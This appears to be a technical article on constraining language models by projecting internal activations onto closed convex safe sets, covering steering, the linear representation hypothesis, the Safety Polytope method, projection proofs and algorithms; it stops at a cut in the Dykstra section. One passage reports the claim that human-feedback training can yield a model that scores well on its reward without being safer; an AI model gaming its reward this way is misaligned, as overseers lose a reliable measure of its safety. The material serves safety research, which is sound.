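# Limiting neural network behaviour by projecting activations onto closed convex sets

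## Activations, limits and convex sets

Projection onto a closed convex set is a way to limit a neural network's behaviour while it runs. A designer chooses a closed convex set C of permitted internal states or outputs, called the safe set. If the network computes a value outside C, the method replaces it with the nearest point in C, and it leaves values already in C unchanged. The geometry is old, but its use inside language models is recent. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learned a flat-sided safe set, the Safety Polytope, from labelled text and steered a model's internal states back towards it during generation.

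### From text to activations

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The next-token distribution is the full list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. In the example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all" has been appended.

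A stack of layers computes the distribution from the text. In a transformer, the standard design for large language models, the first step turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The original transformer had d = 512. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, say that there are usually 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer takes in one vector of length d per token position and outputs another of the same length.

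A layer changes the vector by addition. Its attention part computes a weighted sum of information from the current position and the positions before it. Its feed-forward part then works on each position separately. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, h is the vector at one position, and each layer performs the update

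new h = old h + attention update + feed-forward update.

An activation is the vector h after a given layer at a given position, and it depends on the context. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could still refer to the chicken or the road, and Jurafsky and Martin suggest that its vector might carry aspects of both. The network's weights, by contrast, stay the same for every text once training is finished.

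After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, which gives each token a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Information about the next token is present well before the last layer. Lombardo and colleagues trained a linear map (plus a constant shift) for each layer of eight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to predict the next token from that layer's activation. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, the model's final top prediction was already the map's top prediction at 20% of positions, rising to 35%. A limit on a middle layer therefore acts on information relevant to the output. Later layers keep adding to the activation,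 though, and can preserve or undo the change.

### Changing an activation while the model runs

An activation is a list of numbers, so a program can stop the computation at some layer, overwrite the list and let the remaining layers continue from the new values. Researchers call this steering. The most common form replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and the number α sets the strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses this form as its basic setting. Researchers often obtain v by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering usually needs less data than retraining, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little computation.

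*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that many studies have found steering fragile and very sensitive to the steering strength α, and that a single α often does poorly across varied inputs. An example with two numbers per activation shows one reason. Suppose behaviour is acceptable as long as the first number is at most 3, and steering always subtracts 2 from it. The activation (5, 1) moves to (3, 1), as intended. But (6, 1) moves to (4, 1), which is still over the limit, and (1, 1) moves to (−1, 1) even though it needed no correction.

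Projection makes the size of the change depend on the activation. It sends both (5, 1) and (6, 1) to (3, 1) and leaves (1, 1) in place. The designer still has to choose a number, the threshold 3 instead of the strength 2, and the direction of the limit.

### Distance, half-spaces and polytopes

Finding the nearest point requires a measure of distance. The Euclidean distance between two points is the square root of the sum of their squared coordinate differences. For example, the coordinates of (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 and 4, so the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. The same formula works for points with 512 coordinates or several thousand.

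A set is closed if it contains its own boundary. The disc of all points at distance at most 1 from the origin is closed, but it would not be if its rim were removed. The rim matters because projection moves a point to the nearest point in the set. The point of the closed disc nearest to (2, 0) is (1, 0). Without the rim, (0.9, 0) is near and (0.99, 0) is nearer, but no point is nearest, so the projection is undefined.

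In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe define a convex set as one that contains the line segment between any two of its points x and y, that is, every point (1 − t)x + ty with t between 0 and 1. A filled disc is convex, but a ring is not, because the segment between opposite sides crosses the hole. The core of the projection theorem is that a nonempty closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to any given point.

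The simplest limit is a half-space: all points x with a·x ≤ b, for a fixed direction a and a threshold b. The product a·x multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. With a = (1, 1) and b = 4, the half-space consists of all points whose coordinates sum to at most 4. It contains (1, 2) and excludes (3, 3), and its edge is a straight line. A half-space is closed, since it includes that edge, and it is convex. If x and y both satisfy the limit, then any point between them satisfies

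a·((1 − t)x + ty) = (1 − t)(a·x) + t(a·y) ≤ (1 − t)b + tb = b.

Several limits at once define an intersection, the set of points that satisfy all of them. Adding the limits x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 to the half-space above leaves a filled triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). An intersection of finitely many half-spaces is a polytope, and each half-space supplies one facet, in this case one side of the triangle. A polytope may be unbounded: without the limit on the sum, the triangle becomes a quarter of the plane that extends forever. (Some textbooks reserve "polytope" for the bounded case and call the general one a polyhedron.)

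An intersection of convex sets is convex. If two points lie in both of the convex sets C and D, the segment between them also lies in both, and therefore in their intersection. The same argument works for any number of sets, and an intersection of closed sets is also closed. The textbook appendix *Convex sets* recommends establishing convexity this way, by building a set from simple pieces instead of checking every segment. A designer can therefore add limits one at a time, for example adding a limit on disclosing private data to an existing limit on insults, and the safe set stays closed and convex.

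Limits can contradict each other. No point satisfies both x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≥ 1, so the set of permitted points is empty and there is nothing to project onto. The argument also applies only to limits joined by "and", not to those joined by "or". The points with x₁ ≤ −1 or x₁ ≥ 1 form two separate half-planes, and together these aren't convex, because the midpoint between (−1, 0) and (1, 0) lies in neither. A rule that permits either of two quite different kinds of answer may have this shape.

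### Why a limit might look like a half-space

The expectation that a limit on insults corresponds to a flat boundary among activations comes from the linear representation hypothesis, not from geometry alone. The hypothesis claims that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares these directions to sliders, with each activation having a position on each of thousands of them. If toxicity has such a direction a, then a·x measures how strongly the activation x represents toxicity, and the activations with a·x ≤ b form a half-space.

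An early source of the idea was arithmetic on word vectors, in which the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector is close to the vector for "queen". How well this works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe word vectors reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

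More recent evidence comes largely from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations. A linear probe draws a flat boundary, so its accuracy indicates how well a half-space separates two groups of activations. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers trained linear probes on a small network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes trained to distinguish black from white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, but probes trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The activations were the same in both cases, so a failed probe may only mean that researchers chose the wrong description of the feature.

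Researchers have since reported linear directions for sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy, among others. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, already has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some models. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues would replace it with a claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one distribution of data. This form matters here because a designer who wants to limit toxicity at layer 15 needs the claim to hold for toxicity at that layer, and gains little if it holds elsewhere.

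Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. Even a good linear probe shows only that toxicity can be read from the activations. An intervention is needed to show that the later layers rely on the direction the probe found. If they rely on something else, the model will go on writing insults even when a program pushes every activation below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues cite the hypothesis, and work by Park and others, as a reason to expect flat-sided limits. According to the survey, the theory in that work covers only the last layer, whereas Chen and colleagues intervene at intermediate ones. The experiments probably support their case better. Linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle layers, though nobody has yet explained why.

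### Penalty, filter, projection

A limit a·x ≤ b can serve as a penalty in training, a filter on the output, or a projection. The activation (5, 1), which violates the limit x₁ ≤ 3, illustrates the difference.

A penalty changes the model's weights during training. The developer adds a term to the training loss for each violation, for instance a constant times the excess, which is 2 here, and training adjusts the weights to lower the total. The trained model then runs without extra components. But the penalty only discourages violations, and a prompt unlike anything in training can still produce one. Chen and colleagues also criticise safety training based on human feedback. They say it can yield a model that scores well on the reward without being any safer, and that methods that add safety constraints to it require expensive relabelling of data and retraining.

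A filter leaves the weights unchanged. A program checks whether the activation satisfies the limit, and if it does not, the user gets only a standard refusal. But exceeding the limit by 0.01 has the same effect as exceeding it by 100, so a slightly misplaced threshold makes the filter refuse harmless questions. Chen and colleagues included such a filter among their comparisons and used their own polytope to decide which requests to reject.

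A projection moves (5, 1) to (3, 1), and the model continues from there. The second coordinate is unchanged, so whatever it represents is preserved, and a small excess leads to a small change. The outcome is less predictable than with a filter, which returns a known refusal, because the later layers may not have encountered the corrected activation in training and their response to it has to be tested. Chen and colleagues' correction differs from the textbook projection in that it minimises the sum of absolute coordinate differences instead of the Euclidean distance, and in practice they solve the problem only approximately.

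### From control engineering to language models

Projection onto a convex set comes from constrained optimisation. To minimise a function over a convex set, a projected gradient method takes a downhill step and, if that step leaves the set, moves to the nearest point in the set. Control engineers use the simplest case when a motor accepts only voltages between −10 and 10, so a controller that computes 14 volts sends 10.

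Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, can express such limits as a constrained Markov decision process. The program seeks the highest expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each constrained quantity within a set limit. Chen and colleagues applied this to text by treating the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and harmful language as a violated constraint. Their correction step builds on 2018 work by Dalal and others in constrained reinforcement learning.

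An engineer can write down a voltage limit because volts have a known meaning. Nobody knows in advance what the coordinates of an activation mean, so a limit on activations has to come from labelled examples. The case for convexity is also weaker for activations. In a constrained decision process, a program that tosses a coin to choose between two safe policies has an expected cost halfway between theirs, so it stays within the limit. The midpoint of two activations is a third vector that a coin toss between them can't produce, and the text generated from it may resemble neither of the original texts.

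Evaluating a projection method therefore requires checking both that the corrected point lies in the safe set C and that points in C lead to acceptable behaviour. The first check is a matter of mathematics and numerical computation, while the second depends on how closely C matches the acceptable region, which is the set of activations that actually lead to acceptable behaviour.

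## What the projection guarantees

A corrected activation always lies in the safe set C because of the Hilbert projection theorem: if C is a nonempty closed convex set, then every point x has exactly one nearest point in C. Moreau (1965) already treated this as a known fact in *Proximité et dualité dans un espace hilbertien*. The nearest point is the projection of x onto C, written Px below. The theorem holds in any Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but may have infinitely many dimensions. An activation has finitely many coordinates, so the Euclidean case is enough here. The length of a vector v is ‖v‖ = √(v·v), so ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance between x and y.

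### Exactly one nearest point

To show that a nearest point exists, pick any point c in C and let r be its distance from x. Points of C farther than r from x can't be the nearest, and the remaining points form a closed and bounded set. The distance to x is continuous, and in Euclidean space a continuous function on a nonempty closed and bounded set attains a smallest value. Some point of C therefore attains the smallest distance, d, whether or not C is convex.

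Convexity rules out ties. Suppose that p and q both lie in C at distance d from x, and let m = (p + q)/2 be their midpoint. The parallelogram law, which follows from multiplying out the squares, states that

‖u − v‖² + ‖u + v‖² = 2‖u‖² + 2‖v‖²

for any two vectors u and v. Take u = p − x and v = q − x. Then u − v = p − q and u + v = 2(m − x), so

‖p − q‖² = 4d² − 4‖m − x‖².

C is convex, so it contains m. No point of C is closer to x than distance d, so the right-hand side is at most zero. The left-hand side is a square and can't be negative, so it must be zero, and p = q. Aragón Artacho, Campoy and Tam (2019) prove uniqueness this way in *The Douglas–Rachford Algorithm for Convex and Nonconvex Feasibility Problems*.

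Two examples on the number line show what happens without each condition. Let C be all numbers below 1, which is convex but not closed, and let x = 2. For any number c in C, the number halfway between c and 1 is also in C and is nearer to 2, so there is no nearest point. Now let C be the two-point set {−1, 1}, which is closed but not convex, and let x = 0. Both points are at distance 1. Their midpoint, which the proof needs, is missing from C. (From x = 5 the same set has a single nearest point, but in Euclidean space every closed set that isn't convex produces a tie somewhere.)

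The theorem means that a program can always replace a network's activation x with Px and never has to choose between candidates. The replacement lies in C whatever prompt produced x, including an adversarial prompt unlike anything in the training data. If x is already in C, its nearest point in C is itself, so the program leaves it unchanged. No other point of C would require a smaller change to x than Px does.

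The projection is idempotent, meaning that P(Px) = Px, because Px already lies in C and projecting it again has no effect. C is both the range of the projection and its set of fixed points (Zarantonello, 1973, *Proyecciones sobre conjuntos convexos en el espacio de Hilbert y teoria espectral*). Steering that subtracts 2 from a coordinate is not idempotent, since applying it once takes 5 to 3 and applying it again takes 3 to 1.

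### The angle at the nearest point

Most other properties of the projection follow from one inequality. For every y in C,

(x − Px)·(y − Px) ≤ 0.

To prove it, write p for Px and take any number t with 0 < t ≤ 1. The point p + t(y − p) lies on the segment from p to y, so it belongs to C and can't be nearer to x than p is. Hence

‖x − p‖² ≤ ‖x − p − t(y − p)‖² = ‖x − p‖² − 2t(x − p)·(y − p) + t²‖y − p‖².

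Cancelling ‖x − p‖² and dividing by 2t gives (x − p)·(y − p) ≤ (t/2)‖y − p‖². The left side does not depend on t, and the right side tends to zero as t does, so the left side is at most zero.

The arrow from Px to x and the arrow from Px to any other point of C form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so their inner product is at most zero. If C is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the projection of (3, 3) is (2, 2), the midpoint of the slanted side. The arrow from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is (1, 1), and its inner product with y − (2, 2) is y₁ + y₂ − 4, which is at most zero throughout the triangle. The projection of (6, 1) is the corner (4, 0), and the arrow from (4, 0) to (6, 1) is (2, 1). Its inner products with the arrows from (4, 0) to (0, 0) and (0, 4) are −8 and −4.

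The inequality also works in reverse: if a point p of C satisfies it for every y in C, then p is the projection. To see this, expand

‖x − y‖² = ‖x − p‖² + ‖p − y‖² + 2(x − p)·(p − y).

The last term is at least zero by assumption, so y is at least as far from x as p is. *Fixed Point Strategies in Data Science* (Combettes and Pesquet, 2020) includes this equivalence in the theorem. In practice, the inequality can be used to test whether a claimed projection is correct. For the triangle, a program only needs to check the inequality at the three corners, because every other point of the triangle is a weighted average of them.

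When x is outside C, the inequality also places all of C in a half-space whose edge passes through Px, with x on the other side. So for any single activation outside C, the correction is the same as if that half-space were the only limit, however complicated C is. The half-space depends on the activation and need not be one of the limits the designer wrote down. For (6, 1) it is 2y₁ + y₂ ≤ 8, whose edge isn't a side of the triangle.

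### Nearby activations stay nearby

Now let x and y be any two activations, inside or outside C. Px and Py both belong to C, so the inequality applies at x with Py as the point of C, and at y with Px:

(x − Px)·(Py − Px) ≤ 0 and (y − Py)·(Px − Py) ≤ 0.

Adding them and rearranging gives

‖Px − Py‖² ≤ (x − y)·(Px − Py).

A map with this property is firmly nonexpansive. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the right side is at most ‖x − y‖ ‖Px − Py‖. Dividing by ‖Px − Py‖, when it isn't zero, leaves

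‖Px − Py‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

Projection onto a closed convex set is nonexpansive, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points. In the triangle, (3, 3) and (6, 1) are √13 ≈ 3.6 apart, and their projections (2, 2) and (4, 0) are √8 ≈ 2.8 apart.

Projection onto a closed convex set has no jumps. If two activations differ by 0.01 before projection, they differ by at most 0.01 after it. Cruder rules can lack this property. For example, a rule that subtracts 2 from the first coordinate only when it exceeds 3 leaves 3 unchanged but sends 3.01 to 1.01, so a rounding error at the threshold can change the activation by about 2.

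Moreau also gave a sharper form,

‖Px − Py‖² + ‖(x − Px) − (y − Py)‖² ≤ ‖x − y‖²,

in which the second term compares the two corrections. It follows that the corrections also change no faster than the activations do. In the example the terms on the left are 8 and 1, and the right side is 13. Moreau pointed out that such bounds are useful for numerical work: when a program knows the exact projection of one point, it also knows that the projection of a second point is no farther away than the second point is from the first.

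The projection can shrink the distance between activations to zero. The activations (3, 3), (4, 4) and (10, 10) all go to (2, 2), and a wedge of the plane, including (6, 1), goes to the corner (4, 0). Moreau showed that the points with a given projection always form a closed convex set. If the network encoded something useful in the differences between activations with the same projection, later layers can't recover it from the corrected activation.

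A small change in the activations can still change the generated text abruptly, even though the projection itself has no jumps. *Inversion of Integral Models* (2021) analyses a network that alternates firmly nonexpansive steps with linear ones, and bounds the effect of a disturbance only if the linear part is nonexpansive too. A matrix that multiplies a coordinate by 10 turns a difference of 0.01 into 0.1, and ordinary training of a language model doesn't rule out such matrices. At the output, a small difference may also change which token is most probable.

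Some networks already contain projections. The ReLU, a function that many networks apply inside their layers, replaces every negative number with zero, so (−2, 3) becomes (0, 3). This is the projection onto the set of vectors without negative coordinates (*A Bregman Proximal Viewpoint on Neural Operators*, 2026).

### Which other corrections have these properties?

Moreau studied projection as one case of a larger family. His proximity operator sends x to the point u that minimises

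½‖x − u‖² + f(u),

where f is a convex cost (with a mild continuity condition). If f is zero on C and infinite outside it, the minimiser is the projection onto C. Every map in the family is firmly nonexpansive. On the number line the family is large: according to *Deep Neural Network Structures Solving Variational Inequalities* (2018), it consists of all increasing functions that never enlarge a distance, and it includes many of the functions that networks apply between linear steps.

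A finite penalty gives a softer limit. If f adds a penalty of 1 for each unit by which a coordinate exceeds 3, then 5 moves only to 4, while 3.5 moves to 3. The correction is still continuous, but an activation far enough over the limit stays over it. A designer who worries more about large corrections than about violations might accept that, but would lose the guarantee that the corrected activation lies in the set.

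Fixed-vector steering also belongs to the family. Moreau's examples include every translation (a map that adds the same vector to all points), and h + αv is a translation. It preserves distances exactly, so it has no jumps either, but it does not guarantee that the result lies in C.

Idempotence singles out projections within the class of firmly nonexpansive maps, as Zarantonello showed. The argument takes two lines. Let T be a firmly nonexpansive map on the whole space with T(Tx) = Tx, and let y be any point that T leaves fixed. Putting Ty = y into the definition gives ‖Tx − y‖² ≤ (x − y)·(Tx − y), which rearranges to

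(x − Tx)·(y − Tx) ≤ 0.

That is the inequality for the nearest point, with the set of fixed points of T in place of C. Combettes and Pesquet give the remaining fact, that the fixed points of a nonexpansive map form a closed convex set. So a designer who wants both properties must project onto some closed convex set, and can choose only the set and, as explained below, the distance.

Applying two projections in a row does not always give a projection. Aragón Artacho and colleagues give an example with the horizontal axis and the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. Projecting (1, −2) onto the axis gives (1, 0), and projecting that onto the diagonal gives (½, ½). This point is no longer on the axis, and a second round would move it to (¼, ¼). The combined map still never increases the distance between two points, but it isn't firmly nonexpansive. If a program enforces several limits by correcting for each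 in turn, one pass may therefore not be enough.

### Closer to every point of C

The expansion used to test a claimed projection gives one more result. For every z in C,

‖Px − z‖² ≤ ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − Px‖².

*Subspace methods for min-max problems* (2026) contains a short proof along the same lines. If x lies outside C, projection moves it strictly closer to every point of C, reducing each squared distance by at least the square of the correction's length. For example, moving (3, 3) to (2, 2) reduces the squared distance to the corner (0, 0) from 18 to 8, and to each of the other two corners from 10 to 8.

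Bauschke and Combettes, in *Convex Analysis and Monotone Operator Theory in Hilbert Spaces*, call a sequence Fejér monotone with respect to C if no step takes it farther from any point of C. The distance from such a sequence to C therefore never increases. They use this property to prove that several methods based on repeated projection converge. These methods matter when C is defined by many constraints.

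If some activation z in C would have led to a good answer to the user's question, projection moves the network's activation closer to z, even though z is unknown. But it also moves the activation closer to every bad activation in C. If the good activation lies outside C, projection may move the network's activation away from it. For example, moving from (3, 3) to (2, 2) increases the distance to (5, 5).

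The theorem holds for any nonempty, closed, convex set C, so it doesn't show whether C was well chosen. Suppose the first coordinate measures toxicity and a programmer enters x₁ ≥ 3 instead of x₁ ≤ 3. The program then raises first coordinates below 3 to 3 and leaves the toxic activations unchanged. The output still lies in C, each correction is still the smallest possible, and the output still varies continuously with the input.

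### The smallest correction depends on the distance

Euclidean distance weights every coordinate equally, which is a choice because the coordinates of an activation have no natural units. Let C be the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and let x = (1, 1). The Euclidean projection is (0, 0). Suppose changes to the first coordinate damage the text more, so the designer defines squared distance as 4 times the squared difference in the first coordinate plus the squared difference in the second. Then (0, 0) is at squared distance 5, and the nearest point is (0.6, −0.6), at squared distance 4 × 0.16 + 2.56 = 3.2. Both points satisfy the limit, but which one is the smallest correction depends on the distance used.

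The same guarantees hold for the weighted distance because it comes from an inner product, a way of multiplying two vectors that behaves like the ordinary x·y. *Extended MF-AFBSDDEswCN and stochastic optimal controls of linear system* (2026) states existence, uniqueness, the angle inequality and nonexpansiveness for any inner product on a finite-dimensional space. The projection and the guarantees must use the same inner product, so the weighted projection is nonexpansive in the weighted distance, but not necessarily in the Euclidean one.

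The nearest point may not be unique when distance is the sum of absolute coordinate differences, which doesn't come from an inner product. To bring (1, 1) into the same half-space, a program has to lower the sum of its coordinates by at least 2, which moves it a distance of at least 2. The program can subtract 2 from the second coordinate to reach (1, −1), subtract 2 from the first to reach (−1, 1), or split the reduction between them in any proportion. Every point on the segment between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is therefore equally near to (1, 1).

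Zarantonello (1977), in *Projectors on Convex Sets in Reflexive Banach Spaces*, called nearest-point maps "an unruly class devoid of any algebraic structure" when the distance need not come from an inner product. He replaced them with a different definition of projection, which agrees with the nearest point whenever the distance comes from an inner product.

The choice matters for the Safety Polytope, because Chen and colleagues' correction minimises the sum of absolute differences. An exact solution of that problem would still lie in C and leave points of C unchanged, but it need not be unique or nonexpansive. With the slightly tilted limit 1.01x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the smallest correction is now unique and changes only the first coordinate, which has the larger weight. It sends (1, 1) to about (−0.99, 1) and (1, 2) to about (−1.98, 2), so the Euclidean distance between the two activations grows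 from 1 to about 1.41. When the limit gives d coordinates nearly equal weight, the distance can grow by a factor approaching √d, which is 64 for an activation with 4,096 coordinates.

The tilt can matter even more. If the limit is x₁ + 1.01x₂ ≤ 0 instead, the correction changes only the second coordinate, and (1, 1) goes to about (1, −0.99). When a program learns the coefficients from examples, a difference of 0.01 in one coefficient between two training runs could therefore change which coordinate the correction overwrites. The Euclidean projection of (1, 1) stays within about 0.01 of (0, 0) in both cases.

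## Computing the projection for one limit and for many

When C is a half-space, a program can compute the Euclidean projection with one formula. For the limit a·y ≤ b, with a not zero,

Px = x − max(0, a·x − b) a / ‖a‖².

If x satisfies the limit, the maximum is zero and x stays where it is. Otherwise, write p for the right-hand side. Multiplying out gives a·p = a·x − (a·x − b) = b, so p lies on the edge of C. For every y in C,

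(x − p)·(y − p) = (a·x − b)(a·y − b) / ‖a‖² ≤ 0,

because a·x − b is positive and a·y − b is not. That is the inequality that identifies the nearest point, so p = Px. For the limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and the point (3, 3), the excess a·x − b is 2 and ‖a‖² is 2. The program subtracts (1, 1) and gets (2, 2), as in the triangle.

Ouyang (2020), in *Projecting onto intersections of halfspaces and hyperplanes*, states the formula for any Hilbert space, so it also covers weighted distances. Let the squared length of a vector v be v·Mv, where M is a symmetric matrix that makes this number positive for every nonzero v. The projection becomes

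x − max(0, a·x − b) M⁻¹a / (a·M⁻¹a).

In the earlier example, the weights were 4 and 1, the limit was x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and the point was (1, 1). This gives M⁻¹a = (0.25, 1) and a·M⁻¹a = 1.25, so the correction is (2/1.25)(0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6). The result is (0.6, −0.6), which agrees with the earlier answer. The formula works for any such M, but it doesn't show how to choose one for real activations.

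### Other sets with a direct method

Several other sets also allow a direct calculation. The costs below count additions, multiplications and comparisons, roughly, for an activation with d coordinates.

| Safe set | Projection of x | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | the formula above | 4d |
| Half-space, weighted distance | the formula with M | 4d, once M⁻¹a is available |
| Box, with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each coordinate | raise xᵢ to lᵢ if it is lower, reduce it to uᵢ if it is higher | 2d |
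| Ball with centre c and radius r | c + r(x − c)/‖x − c‖ if x is outside | 5d |
| Subspace spanned by k perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, q_k | (q₁·x)q₁ + … + (q_k·x)q_k | 4kd |
| Probability simplex | add the same number t to every coordinate, then replace negative ones with 0 | proportional to d log d |

With d = 4,096, projecting onto a half-space takes about 16,000 operations. Multiplying the activation by a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 34 million, and each layer of a transformer contains several large matrices. One linear limit therefore adds almost no computation to running the model. Under a weighted distance, finding M⁻¹a can take on the order of d³ operations if M has no special structure, but the program does this once and reuses the result.

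Projecting onto a box takes less computation than projecting onto one slanted half-space, even though the box is the intersection of 2d half-spaces. Each of the box's limits applies to one coordinate, and the squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the program can minimise each term separately.

The probability simplex is the set of vectors, such as next-token distributions, that have no negative coordinates and sum to 1. To project onto it, a program adds the same shift t to every coordinate and replaces any negative results with 0, so the difficulty is finding t. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang (2013), in *Projection onto the probability simplex*, give a short proof of a method based on sorting. For each j, the program computes the shift that would make the j largest coordinates sum to 1, then uses the shift for the largest j that leaves all j of them positive. For example,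 (0.9, 0.6, −0.1) sums to 1.4. Making all three coordinates sum to 1 takes a shift of about −0.13, which leaves the last one negative. Making the two largest sum to 1 takes a shift of −0.25 and leaves both positive, so t = −0.25 and the projection is (0.65, 0.35, 0). Sorting takes most of the running time. *Hardware Based Projection onto The Parity Polytope and Probability Simplex* (2016) mentions a variant whose expected running time is proportional to the number of coordinates, d, although its worst case is proportional to d².

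### The quadratic program for a polytope

Now let C be a polytope with m limits aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ. Projecting x onto it means solving

minimise ½‖y − x‖² subject to aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic in y and the limits are linear. *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (Vestini and Kempf, 2025) states that no closed-form solution is known for arbitrary polytopes.

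A limit is active if the projection lies on its edge, so that aᵢ·p = bᵢ, and inactive if there is room to spare. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a solution, use this distinction. A point p is the projection exactly when it satisfies every limit and there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, equal to zero for every inactive limit, with

x − p = λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ.

The correction is thus a sum of pushes, one from each active limit, each going straight back across that limit's edge. These conditions are sufficient because, for any y in C, they make (x − p)·(y − p) equal to the sum of the terms λᵢ(aᵢ·y − bᵢ), none of which is positive. For example, the projection of (6, 1) onto the triangle was the corner (4, 0). The active limits there are x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, with direction (1, 1), and −x₂ ≤ 0, with direction (0, −1). Here x − p = (2, 1) = 2(1, 1) + 1(0, −1), and since the multipliers 2 and 1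 are both positive, the corner meets the conditions.

If the active limits were known, computing the projection would only require solving a system of linear equations. Ouyang gives the formula for the case where the active directions are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others). It uses a table of the inner products aᵢ·aⱼ for the active limits, and solving the system takes on the order of k³ operations for k active limits. But the active set depends on x. Ouyang's paper lists the four possibilities for two limits (neither, one, the other, both) with a formula for each, but twenty limits have 2²⁰ possibilities, or just over a million.

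General solvers search for the active set without trying every possibility. They can also work with m unknowns instead of d, by looking for the numbers λᵢ that minimise

½‖λ₁a₁ + … + λₘaₘ‖² − λ₁(a₁·x − b₁) − … − λₘ(aₘ·x − bₘ)

with every λᵢ ≥ 0. The inner products aᵢ·aⱼ stay the same for all activations, so the program can compute them in advance. For each new activation it spends about 2md operations on the excesses aᵢ·x − bᵢ, and if none is positive it can stop. Otherwise a typical solver takes some tens of steps, each costing on the order of m³. With d = 4,096 and 20 limits, that is about 160,000 operations for the check and 8,000 or so per step. With 1,000 limits the check takes 8 million and a single step about a billion. A few dozen limits are cheap, then, but thousands may cost more than the layer they correct, unless their structure allows a shortcut as it does for the box.

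### Projecting onto one limit after another

The projection for a single limit has a simple formula, so a program could apply the projection for each limit in turn and repeat the round until nothing changes. If C is not empty, this method, called alternating projection, converges to a point of C, but not necessarily the one nearest to the original activation.

Suppose the program starts from (2, 1) with the limits x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂. Projecting onto x₂ ≤ 0 gives (2, 0). This exceeds the limit x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 by 2, so the program subtracts (1, −1) and gets (1, 1). After this first round, the point again exceeds the limit x₂ ≤ 0 by 1, as it did at the start. The next rounds end at (½, ½), (¼, ¼) and so on. The points approach (0, 0), which is the point of C nearest to (2, 1) because (2, 1) = 3(0, 1) + 2(1, −1) and both coefficients are positive. The excess is about 0.002 after ten rounds and never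 reaches zero.

If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 replaces x₁ ≤ x₂, the program again moves from (2, 1) to (2, 0), then subtracts (1, 1) to reach (1, −1). This point satisfies both limits, so the method stops after one round. But (0.5, −0.5) also satisfies both and is nearer to (2, 1), at a distance of about 2.12 compared with 2.24 for (1, −1). If the program had applied the limits in the opposite order, it would have moved straight from (2, 1) to (0.5, −0.5) and stopped there.

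In Ouyang's results, the sign of a₁·a₂ explains both outcomes. When this product is negative, each correction can partly undo the other, and the method converges to the nearest point. In the example with x₁ ≤ x₂, the product is (0, 1)·(1, −1) = −1. Each round multiplies the distance to the nearest point by at most |a₁·a₂| / (‖a₁‖ ‖a₂‖), which is about 0.71 here, though the excess in the example halves. When the product is positive, each correction also helps meet the other limit, so one round always ends in C, but the program may have corrected too much. This is the case in the example with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, where the product is +1. If the product is zero, one round gives the exact projection.

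The order can matter for other sets too. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) shows that projecting first onto a closed convex cone and then onto a ball centred at the origin gives the exact projection onto their intersection. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points, such as the intersection of half-spaces whose thresholds are all 0. If the cone is the set of points with non-negative coordinates and the ball has radius 1, the point (3, −4) goes to (3, 0) and then to (1, 0), the nearest point in both sets. Projecting onto the ball first gives (0.6, −0.8) and then (0.6, 0), which is farther from the original point.

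### Dykstra's algorithm

Alternating projection ended at the wrong point, (1, −1), because its first correction was unnecessary. The program lowered the second coordinate from 1 to 0 to satisfy x₂ ≤ 0, but the correction for x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 would have lowered it far enough on its own. Dykstra's algorithm can undo such a correction. For each limit, the program stores the latest correction as the point before projection minus the point after. Before projecting onto that limit again, it adds this difference to the current point. It then projects the result and stores the new difference.

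These are all the steps from (2, 1), with both stored corrections starting at (0, 0):

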